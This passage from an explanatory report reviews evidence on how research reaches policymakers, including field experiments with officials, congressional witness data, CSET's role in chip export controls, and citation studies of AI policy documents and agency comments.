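In the control group, 31.7% adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that by an estimated 10.3 points. Because younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend, the researchers compared all invited mayors with all the others, rather than attendees with non-attendees. They attributed the whole difference to the 38% of invited mayors who attended. Dividing that difference, about 4 points, by 0.38 gives roughly the 10 points they report.

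The standard error on that estimate is 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 21, and the result is borderline statistically significant. Two other findings support it. Tax officials in those municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, and the session had no effect on the use of electronic purchasing, which the session didn't cover.

Hjort and colleagues caution that some mayors may have adopted the letters because the session reminded them that the letters existed, and that a recommendation without research might have worked as well. The researchers also chose the policy because it was cheap, easy and uncontroversial. A mayor could adopt it without asking a legislature or defeating an opponent.

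### How officials weigh a study

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials to predict how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in return for the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimate about 30% of the way towards it. They adjusted more for larger studies, though the difference was probably smaller than the statistics justified. About a quarter did not change their estimate at all.

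Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran similar experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. At the start, policymakers were more optimistic and more certain than researchers that development programmes worked, although they said they knew less about them. After seeing evaluation results, they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also took little account of confidence intervals, so an imprecise estimate could change their beliefs almost as much as a precise one.

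The two teams disagree about whether officials give more weight to good news. Hjort and colleagues found that officials gave better-than-expected results about the same weight as disappointing ones. The difference was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.07, so a modest bias towards good news is consistent with their data, but a large one is not. The experiments covered different officials and programmes, which may explain the disagreement.

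If Vivalt and Coville are right, a think tank will find it easier to promote a new programme than to end a bad one. In the United States, Nakajima (2021) found that state and local education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. These preferences would favour a large local survey over a small randomised trial from elsewhere, even when the trial is better evidence of cause and effect.

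### When cities ignore their own results

Governments may not adopt a change even after testing it themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to letters and emails. City staff had helped design each trial, and lawyers and managers had approved the wording in advance, but the cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases.

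The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the versions that had performed worse than the existing approach and 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit. Adoption was higher for the third of trials with the largest effects (38%) than for the third with the smallest (17%), but that gap could be due to chance.

Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 67% of trials where they had (14 of 21), and in 12% where the communication was new (6 of 52). Academics and nudge-unit staff had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55. Cities weren't randomly assigned to have an existing letter, but the gap persisted when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. They think the main cause is inertia, because staff already sent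 the old letter and could easily change its wording, whereas a new letter needed a new routine.

When asked what a trial had found, 14 of 15 city contacts remembered correctly, sometimes years later, so ignorance of the results doesn't seem to explain why cities failed to adopt some effective versions. City employees said they needed leaders to make the change a priority, and rated stronger evidence among the least useful kinds of help. If the cities had adopted every effective version, the average gain would have been about three times what they achieved.

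### From reminder letters to statutes

| Experiment | What policymakers could do | What it cost them | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley and colleagues | Put research language in a bill | A few lines of text | 23.3% more offices did so |
| Scott and colleagues | Post research language about COVID-19 | A few minutes | 24% more posts |
| Zelizer | Cosponsor a veterans' bill | A public commitment | About 5 points |
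| Camp and colleagues, staffer | Cosponsor a veterans' bill | A public commitment | 4 points |
| Camp and colleagues, outside advocates | Cosponsor a bill or tweet support | A public commitment | No increase |
| Hjort and colleagues | Send tax reminders | Postage and staff time | 10.3 points for mayors who attended |

All the actions in the table are easy, and one person or office could take any of them alone. Passing a contested law requires a majority, usually in two chambers, over the opposition of people who would lose from it. None of these experiments measured whether research changed a law.

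Briefings can win over individual members without changing whether a bill passes. If a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, and briefing every member turns five noes into ayes, the briefings change the outcome only if the bill would otherwise have had between 46 and 50 votes. Five is probably too high, because Zelizer's results suggest that briefings mostly move members who already lean towards the bill, many of whom would have voted for it anyway.

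Research may have more effect on a bill's wording, because a few people decide the wording and most of them want the bill to work. The trial in Congress is some evidence for this. The idea also fits Kingdon's account, in which experts have more influence over what a proposal contains than over when it gets its chance.

### What follows for AI laws

None of these experiments concerned AI, so applying them to AI legislation requires extrapolation. The safest lesson is probably that governments more easily change something they already do than start something new. If they are slow to adopt even a better letter when they have no routine for sending it, a proposal that adds an AI question to a form an agency already collects should be easier to adopt than one that needs a new office. The evidence from cities is only suggestive, because a statute, unlike a letter, can create an office and a budget.

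The Brazilian mayors were also told that several randomised trials had tested this exact policy and found that it worked. AI researchers can seldom offer such evidence, because few AI rules have been in force long enough for anyone to evaluate them. A briefing on frontier models has to rely more on argument, forecasts and laboratory tests, and we don't know whether legislators would respond to these as the mayors responded to trial results. If officials pay little attention to uncertainty, as Vivalt and Coville found, a confident forecast may persuade them as easily as a well-supported one.

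Someone could use Zelizer's design to run such a trial in state legislatures, which have considered well over a thousand AI bills since 2023. A nonpartisan legislative office could pick bills at random for each member, brief the member on those, and then compare cosponsorships, amendments and committee votes with and without a briefing. If the office did not want to withhold briefings from anyone, it could copy the Australian trial described in Williamson's *Supporting Policy In Health with Research*. In that trial, six health policy agencies all received help with using research, but started at different times in random order, so agencies still waiting could serve as the comparison.

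The small number of members would seriously limit a trial in Congress. Even if all 535 members' offices took part and were split in half, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more, assuming half of the offices would show the outcome anyway. Detecting the 4-point gap between invited and uninvited Brazilian mayors would take about 2,200 participants in each group. Randomising bills as well as members gives more comparisons, which is partly why Zelizer could learn something from 76 legislators.

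An average across members could also miss the people who matter most. If one committee chair decides whether a bill on frontier AI gets a hearing, a researcher who persuades that chair may have changed the law, but a trial can't measure the effect on one person, who can't be in both the treatment and control groups. A trial would also miss the slow influence that Weiss described. Members in the control group read the same newspapers and talk to the same colleagues as those in the treatment group, so an idea that spreads through the capital over ten years would reach both groups, and the trial would show no effect.

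## Do people carry research into government?

Researchers can testify at a hearing or take a job in the office that makes the decision. Both routes leave public records, because Congress publishes its witness lists and administrations announce their senior appointments. These records show who had a chance to influence policy, but it is much harder to tell what they did with that chance.

### Who gets invited to testify

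For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled a list of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. Federal agency officials were the largest group, at 25%. Think tanks and universities together supplied 8.45%, slightly less than companies. Congress now hears from about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s, so competition for places has grown.

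The committee chair has the final say over the witness list, although since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call some of its own witnesses. Ban and colleagues argue that chairs want expert analysis most when they have no position to defend. They tested this by comparing House hearings on a specific bill with hearings without one, allowing for differences between committees, subjects and years. When there was no bill, a larger share of witnesses came from think tanks, universities, agencies and companies. Committees considering a bill relied more on unions, trade associations and membership groups, who could tell them which voters and interests would object. Ban, Park and You explain in *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025) that members who have not yet committed themselves are more open to differing views.

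That fits Kingdon's account, in which experts work on proposals before the political fight begins. It is weaker evidence that members learn anything, because Ban and colleagues infer the chair's intentions from the absence of a bill, and a chair can also hold a hearing without a bill to publicise an issue.

The choice of witnesses also depends on which party holds the White House. When the president and the House majority belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses from agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by 2 points, from an average of 9.3%. Committees invited fewer agency witnesses mainly on subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. A majority that distrusts the president's officials still needs experts, so it looks for them elsewhere. A think tank can therefore get more invitations after an election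 even if its research hasn't improved.

An invitation to testify does not guarantee a serious hearing either. In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You used hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 to measure how members questioned witnesses. Members of both parties grandstanded more with researchers than with other witnesses, particularly with researchers from think tanks and on polarised issues. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, especially when the witness came from a university.

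Many academics now testify through think tanks. In *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, Maher, Seguin and colleagues found 15,506 appearances by social scientists, about 1.8% of all testimony. Economists appeared more than four times as often as political scientists. Of the 15,506 appearances, 1,884 were for think tanks, and that share has been growing. The researchers warn that their data cannot show how Congress used the testimony or what influence it had.

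### New subjects and the first AI hearings

Academics seem to be better represented at congressional hearings when the subject is new. Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* compares the summary of each hearing from 1969 to 2021 with summaries of earlier hearings on the same topic. It counts a hearing as more novel if its summary uses words that had never appeared before, relies less on familiar ones, or differs more in meaning from recent summaries. Researchers from major research universities made up a larger share of the witnesses at novel hearings. As a subject became established, their share fell and the shares of think tanks and federal agencies rose.

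Dye's explanation is that academics can study a problem that no politician cares about yet, because their careers don't depend on politicians' attention. Think tanks have less reason to work on a subject that may never reach Congress. If this is right, pressing academics to be more relevant to current debates could leave Congress with fewer experts on the next new subject.

The first prominent hearings on regulating AI roughly fit the pattern. Between May and September 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard nine witnesses at three hearings. Five came from companies (OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia) and four were academics (Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Woodrow Hartzog). None represented a think tank. These hearings are only an illustration, though, and Jason Matheny, the president of the think tank RAND, testified on AI to two other Senate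 panels that spring.

The committee that takes up a subject probably matters as well. *Where Have All the Experts Gone?*, a study of the national security committees of both chambers from 1995 to 2020, found large differences in how much the committees used academics and think tanks. Routine duties and lack of time also limited the openings for expert witnesses. An AI researcher's chance of being consulted may therefore depend partly on which committee handles a bill, whatever the quality of the research.

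### Think tanks and Congress's own analysts

In 1995 a new Republican majority cut spending on committee staff by more than 20%, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. The majority also closed the Office of Technology Assessment and cut staff at the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office by more than 20%. There are anecdotes that Speaker Newt Gingrich considered abolishing the Congressional Research Service because partisan think tanks could do similar work.

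*Information Wars* (Fagan, 2020), a dissertation on the think tanks closest to the two parties, counts congressional witnesses from four of them. The Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute lean Republican, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities lean Democratic. Their staff testified 856 times between 1973 and 2016. The number of their witnesses per hearing jumped in 1995 and 1996, fell back, and started rising again in the late 2000s. Meanwhile, Congress's analytical agencies lost about a quarter of their staff in 1995 and another 12% after a 2011 budget law.

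In the dissertation, the second line is the number of people the agencies employed, most of whom never testified. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* describes it as "staff witnesses" from the agencies. Because the two lines also look like mirror images on a chart, readers could conclude that Congress replaced its own witnesses with partisan ones, which the data don't show.

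Fagan concludes that conservative Republicans cut Congress's own capacity and replaced it with partisan information. Fagan also considered whether a Congress with fewer staff needed more outside help of every kind, but in that case universities should have gained too. Instead, the number of witnesses from Harvard, Stanford and Yale fell from 0.07 per hearing to 0.03, and the Brookings Institution's numbers stayed flat. The timing also supports Fagan's conclusion, since Heritage and American Enterprise Institute researchers testified heavily in 1995 for proposals that had started at their own institutes.

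The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment offers a better test. Two House committees, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, had requested far more reports from it than most other committees. Ban and colleagues compared these two with other committees before and after the closure, and found that the share of research witnesses in the two committees dropped by at least 24% relative to the others. The office's staff had helped committees find their way around the scientific community and judge competing experts, so without them committees may have had more trouble working out whom to call.

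Only two committees were in the affected group, so the estimate is less secure than the size of the dataset implies. Still, it suggests that analysts inside Congress and researchers outside it may depend on each other, so cutting the analysts won't necessarily create demand for outside research on AI.

Fagan also argues, more broadly, that these think tanks helped to polarise Congress. Think tank testimony and polarisation both rose over four decades, as did many other things, so Fagan removed the long-term trend from each. The rate of think tank testimony in one Congress then predicted polarisation in the next, explaining about 21% of the remaining variation. This is suggestive, but it rests on about twenty data points. More ideological new members could also have invited the think tanks and then voted along party lines.

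### What revolving-door studies measure

Most research on the revolving door concerns lobbyists, because American law has required them since 1995 to disclose their clients and what those clients spend. Former congressional staff often become lobbyists. Critics think clients are paying for access to the lobbyist's old boss, while lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure. Revenue alone can't show who is right, because former staff have both access and knowledge.

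*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) uses senators' departures from office to separate the value of lobbyists' knowledge from the value of their connections. When a senator leaves office, a former aide who now works as a lobbyist still knows as much about health policy or Senate procedure, but no longer has a connection to a serving senator. If clients paid only for knowledge, the lobbyist's revenue should stay about the same.

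Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. *The Power of K Street*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen's article about an earlier version of the work, puts the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical practice, lasting at least three years. The drop was larger when the departing politician was more senior. It was also sudden, which helps to rule out the possibility that less able aides had worked for less successful senators and that both careers were already declining. The article also cites an older survey in which lobbyists said knowledge was more important than contacts, which is another reason to be careful with what people say about their own influence.

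The study estimates how much clients pay for a lobbyist's connection to a senator, but not what the connection achieved. Clients pay for what they expect access to do, and they could be wrong. Lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue after the senator left, so the result doesn't show that their knowledge is worthless.

The same test doesn't work directly for think tank researchers, because they don't charge legislators by the hour. A reasonable substitute would be to find senators who once employed a think tank's analyst and check whether their committees cite that think tank less often after they retire. A sharp drop would suggest that the committees had relied on the relationship as much as the research.

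### Think tank staff in government

The evidence on think tank staff is mostly counts and individual stories. In Fagan's figures for Trump's first administration, Heritage was the second most common previous employer of appointees, after Trump's own campaign, and the American Enterprise Institute was fourth. Both supplied more people than Harvard or Brookings. Among Democrats, the Center for American Progress produced a 665-page plan covering 56 agencies before Barack Obama took office. Many of the people who wrote it went on to work at the agencies they had written about, including the new heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the White House budget office.

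When a think tank's plan matches later policy, as with Russell Vought and Project 2025, the match is therefore weak evidence that the think tank persuaded anyone. Many of a party's officials work at its think tanks between administrations. Someone who leaves the White House, spends four years at an institute and returns may have brought the party's ideas to the institute instead of the other way round.

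Sometimes people carry knowledge out of government and back in. In early 2010, Democrats lost the sixtieth Senate vote they needed to finish the Affordable Care Act in the usual way. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities had recently hired analysts from the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service, and they wrote a memo setting out 13 steps for completing the reform through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. In the Niskanen Center interview, Fagan says that the memo reached the White House and convinced Obama. Democrats did use reconciliation, but Senate leaders had their own procedural experts, who might have proposed the same route, and they would have needed the votes with or without the memo.

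### From Georgetown to the chip controls

The best-known case in AI policy concerns computer chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET is an exception to Dye's theory because a donor paid it to build expertise on AI before Congress showed much interest. Matheny, its founding director, had previously run the American intelligence services' research agency.

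In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Advanced chip factories need machines that only a few companies make, most of them in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan and Flynn argued that if those three governments withheld the machines, China would struggle to make advanced chips and would have to keep importing them. In January 2021 Khan and colleagues published a longer study of which countries were strong at each step of the supply chain.

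People from CSET then moved into the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow there, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security in January 2021. Matheny took a senior White House post in technology and national security that March, and Khan also joined the council's staff. Matheny left to run RAND in July 2022. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. It also restricted the help Americans could give to advanced chip factories in China.

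The research was available in time, and it certainly influenced at least one person, Khan, who had written it. The policy only partly matches the paper. The equipment controls follow its logic closely, but the restriction on selling the chips themselves goes further than a plan to keep China dependent on imported chips would. It is harder to tell whether the rule would have been adopted without the research, because there are several plausible explanations for it.

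| Explanation | Evidence for it | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's research shaped the rule | Khan was on the council's staff, and the equipment controls target steps he had mapped | The rule also restricted the chips themselves |
| The administration hired people who already shared its aims | Biden's team wanted to compete with China in technology before it took office | Wanting to compete does not dictate which machines to restrict |
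| The policy was already under way | The Trump administration restricted Huawei in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, and pressed the Dutch to withhold their most advanced chipmaking machines | These steps concerned particular firms or machines, and the 2022 rule was much broader |
| Officials feared military uses | In April 2021 the Commerce Department restricted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations over military work | This explains the aim better than the method |

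Some tightening would probably have happened without CSET. The Trump administration had begun pressing the Dutch before the 2020 paper appeared, so the idea that machines were the weak point can't have come from the paper. The research more plausibly helped officials see how the pieces fitted together and write broad controls sooner.

In its final report in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China. The report seems to support the research, but it is only partly independent evidence because Matheny was one of the commissioners. The drafts and memos that could settle the matter are in presidential records, which will stay closed until at least 2030.

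This well-known case is also limited evidence about legislation. A 2018 law had already given the executive branch the power to control exports, so officials could issue the rule without a vote in Congress. A researcher who becomes a congressional aide still has to persuade the member, who then needs a majority to pass a bill.

The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 was much better than what Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging each application separately.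 The core restrictions on chipmaking equipment remained.

The staff who had come from CSET were gone by then. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which a connection ends and everything else stays the same. The part of the policy closest to the research remained after the staff left, while the part that went beyond the research was loosened within a year. But the president had also changed, and Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to lobby for chip sales, so the comparison can't separate the influence of the staff from that of the politics around them.

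### Fellowships and who pays for them

Fellowships bring in specialists who might never get an appointment. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and later began placing them in federal agencies too. TechCongress has sent technologists to congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. An outside organisation usually pays the fellow, who works for a year or so under the office's direction.

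A congressional office thus gets an extra member of staff at little or no cost. Political scientists call this kind of help a legislative subsidy, because it helps legislators do more work on issues they already care about. On that theory, an AI fellow would mainly increase the time an office spends on AI and improve its drafting, with less effect on the member's opinions. The study of staff and science fellows by Akerlof and colleagues is consistent with this, since it found that offices mostly used scientific information to support positions they already held.

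In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through Horizon, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and in congressional offices working on AI. It also reported on the foundation's support for AI fellows placed through the AAAS. Critics told Politico that the network was directing attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also worried that it favoured rules that would suit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. (The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

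Horizon responds that it is nonpartisan, takes no positions on policy and leaves host offices to choose and supervise their fellows. Its supporters add that Congress has very few staff who understand the technology and does not pay enough to attract more. An office can refuse a fellow or ignore the fellow's advice, but it can only choose from the candidates it is offered, and a programme's funders can influence who applies and what fellows are taught.

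Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not what they changed. A programme that receives more requests from offices than it has fellows could find out by choosing among the suitable offices at random. A year later, it could compare the bills, amendments and hearing questions of the offices that got a fellow with those of the offices that didn't.

Politico reported in a second article, in December 2023, that RAND staff had helped to draft the executive order on AI that Biden had signed that October, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The order included a requirement to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. RAND confirmed that its staff had been involved and said that they had provided technical expertise at the White House's request.

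That confirmation is better evidence of contact than most think tanks can offer. It also means officials had already decided to act, which limits how much of the order RAND could have caused. Matheny was leading RAND by then, and Jeff Alstott, one of the RAND researchers involved, had also worked in the Biden White House. Both knew what officials needed and whom to call.

Open Philanthropy had therefore funded the centre where several officials had worked, fellows in the offices dealing with AI, and part of the think tank that helped with the order. An official who heard similar views from all three should not have treated them as three independent opinions, though the funding does not show that Open Philanthropy dictated anyone's advice.

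Researchers with different priorities have also concluded that access matters. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) write about sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it. They object to the common advice to simply "translate" findings for policymakers, because it oversimplifies policymaking. From two case studies, they argue that such research enters AI governance through meaningful relationships.

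Their argument fits the trial's result in Congress, although staffers there mostly formed lasting ties with the programme's employees, not the researchers. Case studies also can't show how often equally good relationships had no effect, and three of the four authors work at Data & Society, an institute that produces this kind of research and has an interest in its success. If they are right, shorter briefs will do little for a university team that visits Washington twice a year. The team would do better to work through an organisation with permanent staff there, and those organisations need donors.

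## Which AI research appears in policy documents?

The large studies of citations in Congress use data from before Congress paid much attention to AI. Several teams have since studied AI alone, using national strategies, international guidelines, think tank reports and the comments that companies and researchers send to federal agencies. Few of these documents are laws, so the studies mostly show which research circulates among people who write about AI policy.

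In *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024) used Overton to make an early map of the research cited in AI policy documents. They found that the number of these documents had grown substantially since 2018, led by the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations such as the OECD. The United States was also central to producing and funding the cited research, most of which came from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

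That is odd for AI, because its researchers publish mainly through conferences and preprints. Officials may prefer journals they have heard of, though Overton's trouble with conference papers probably explains some of the pattern. An older search for preprints suggests that the software wasn't the only reason. *MAIR* (2021) searched 196 AI policy documents, from collections held by the OECD and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, for citations of 164,105 papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. Only 37 of the documents cited any of these papers, and together they cited 146.

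### Research at second hand

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, studied how research gets into these documents. They collected 9,963 policy documents on AI and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. A link is direct if the policy document cites the article, and indirect if it cites another policy document that cites the article. A link is also reinforced if more than one route connects the document to the article. For example, if a ministry's AI strategy cites both a paper on biased hiring software and an OECD report that cites the same paper, the strategy's link to the paper is direct and reinforced.

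Combining the two distinctions gives four pathways. The two direct pathways made up 3.41% and 2.81% of the links, and the two indirect ones 44.95% and 48.83%, so about 94% of all links ran through another policy document. Reinforced and unreinforced links were about equally common.

Much of the 94% arises because each report a document cites adds all of that report's references as indirect links, so the figure doesn't show that officials get nearly all their research second-hand. If a strategy cites ten papers and five reports, and each report cites 30 other papers, it has ten direct links and 150 indirect ones. That makes 94% of its links indirect, even though it cites twice as many papers as reports. Cao and colleagues' totals give almost exactly those averages, with about ten direct and 150 indirect links per document.

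An indirect link is also weak evidence that the research influenced anyone. The strategy's writers may have cited the OECD report for its definition of an AI system and never opened the chapter that discusses the hiring paper. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, found that intergovernmental organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of papers published since 2015, but that chains of citations connected 93.3% of papers to one of these organisations' documents. Such links are too common to show which papers mattered, though this test is much looser than Cao and colleagues' single step, because the chains can be several steps long and run in either direction.

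Cao and colleagues argue that reinforcement often indicates a stronger influence, which is plausible because an official who sees the same finding in three reports is more likely to remember it. But reinforcement may partly measure how well connected a publisher is, since a document with a long reference list has more routes to any given paper, and institutions that work together cite each other's reports.

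Documents from EU institutions and intergovernmental organisations tended to have indirect, reinforced links to research, while those from national governments, such as Spain's and Singapore's, were more likely to cite articles directly. Intergovernmental organisations' documents were also the main intermediaries between research and other institutions' documents. Documents that were linked to an article through an intermediary often came from the same region or type of institution as that intermediary.

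Research from EU countries mostly served the EU and intergovernmental organisations, while American research supported policymaking in the United States and abroad. Policy documents drew heavily on the social sciences, particularly through indirect and reinforced links, but were increasingly drawing on the natural sciences.

If these patterns hold, a paper cited in one widely used OECD report may be cited indirectly by more national strategies than years of briefings could reach. Unlike the knowledge creep that Weiss described, a chain of citations can be traced. But it shows only that each document cited the one before, so a historian would still have to check whether the idea was passed on too.

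### A small circle, still open in AI

Asatani and colleagues also looked at whose research intergovernmental organisations cite. They took 230,737 papers that these organisations cited in documents from 2015 to 2023 and sorted them into 23 fields, based on which papers cited each other. They divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, ranked the authors in each field by their credit, and counted down the list until they had accounted for 30% of the papers.

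In climate modelling, 258 people, or 0.62% of the field's authors, were enough to reach 30%. In the field the researchers labelled "Data Science & AI", it took 3.5% of the authors. AI also lacked a core of scientists who wrote papers together, and no single organisation dominated its citations.

Climate science has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which recruits scientists to assess the research every few years. Of the 258 leading climate modellers, 97 had written for it. AI had nothing similar in the years the data cover. The closest equivalent, the International AI Safety Report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in full only in 2025. Asatani and colleagues interpret the AI result as a sign that influence is more dispersed in AI governance, but their category includes data science generally, so the figure for governance alone could differ.

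They then tried to find out whether organisations cite leading climate scientists because of what they study or because of who they are. They paired 2,450 of these scientists' papers with papers by other people that had very similar abstracts. Policy documents had cited 50.1% of the leading scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. The researchers suggest that close relationships with officials may explain the gap. But they had chosen the leading scientists because policy documents cited them so often, so a gap was almost guaranteed. Some of the gap may also come from scientists citing their own papers in the IPCC reports they help to write.

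Their better evidence comes from using authors' earlier records to predict later citations. A paper had more than a 10% chance of being cited by an intergovernmental organisation if one of its authors already had at least eight papers cited that way, compared with 0.71% for papers in general. The chance was 30% if the paper itself cited more than eight papers that had already appeared in policy documents, and 0.25% if it cited none. Some of this must reflect subject matter, because a paper on vaccines is more likely than one on algebra to have either advantage. But it seems hard for newcomers to an established field to get policymakers' attention. It may be easier in AI, at least until the field has its own regular advisers.

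### What commenters offer to agencies

When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a docket, a public file of the comments it receives. Tran and colleagues mainly used dockets to study the evidence people submit on AI. They searched the Federal Register, where the government publishes official notices, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to an official response, such as guidance or a report.

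The dockets held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues dropped the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed copies sent by mass campaigns. That left 2,664, most of them from organisations with the time to write long comments.

The citations were hard to find because commenters put them in links, footnotes or reference lists and follow no standard format. The team marked up just over 100 comments by hand, which gave them 4,813 examples. They wrote a separate prompt for each style of citation and had a language model extract the rest. On the hand-marked comments, the model found about 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. It found only 65% of the commenters' affiliations, so the team used the government's records of who had commented wherever they could.

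The team sorted most of the citations by type using fixed rules, such as treating a .gov address as a government source. A second language model and human coders sorted the rest.

| Type of source | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, including news and social media | 14,403 | 54% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government documents | 5,095 | 19% |
| Laws and other legal sources | 1,678 | 6% |

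Companies cited less than any other kind of organisation. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. The gap was widest for research. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did, though the data are consistent with anything from about five to 15 times. Government bodies cited them between five and six times as often, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited no more research than companies but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms describing their experience and associations making the legal case.

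Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which regulated companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in these comments. Their conclusion applies only to the comments, and they note that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A company can also describe unpublished tests of its own product without citing anything, and counting citations would miss that evidence.

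Another problem is that the website category mixes blog posts with technical reports. AI developers and safety organisations publish a lot of their research on their own sites, and think tanks publish nearly everything there, so some of the 14,403 website citations must be to research. Companies relied on websites most in their comments.

Tran and colleagues interpret the differences using the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who present evidence that narrows the choice to a favoured policy, and honest brokers, who try to widen the range of options. They classify companies as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because civil society groups cited every type of source more often. That seems generous to civil society groups, since a campaign group can cite journals, statutes, newspapers and government reports that all support the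 same demand. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment supports.

### Thirty-eight commenters

Tran and colleagues found that 55.8% of 779 commenters cited a website or research paper from their own organisation at least once. The differences between types of commenter were too small to be reliable. They had expected AI companies to cite themselves more than others did, because public health researchers had found that food companies referred to their own evidence more often than other commenters.

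Individual organisations differed much more. Thirty-eight commenters, 5% of all commenters, produced 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, an average of about 55 each. The rest averaged just over two. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations.

An agency that reads several long comments from one of these organisations will see a lot of that organisation's work, and may overestimate how widely other experts accept it. But self-citation isn't always a fault. An institute that has run the only study of a problem has nobody else to cite, and sending the study to the agency is what advocates of evidence-based policy ask researchers to do. The definition also includes some harmless cases, such as a law professor citing a computer scientist at the same university whom she has never met. This may be one reason universities had the highest rate of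 self-citation among research articles, at 40.3%.

Companies cited their own research articles less often, in 15.6% of cases, but 64.1% of those self-citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The 64.1% figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a finding to investigate further. If it holds up, agencies mostly see companies' research on their own technology before any outside reviewer has approved it.

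All these figures measure the evidence that commenters offered to agencies, not the evidence that agencies used. Tran and colleagues could not test for use because many of the dockets have not led to a rule, and they did not examine why commenters cited each source. They do cite a survey by Topazian and colleagues in which 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. That is encouraging for researchers, but the survey records what officials remember valuing, and environmental regulators have decades of experience with technical evidence that most agencies lack on AI. Research cited by government staff, as in the bill analyses that California's legislative staff write, would be one step closer to a decision.

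### Preprints as evidence

Tran and colleagues classified 4,451 citations to research articles by publication status and found that 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. They used each paper's status on the day the commenter submitted the comment citing it, so a preprint that a journal accepted a month later still counted as a preprint. The raw share of preprints ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

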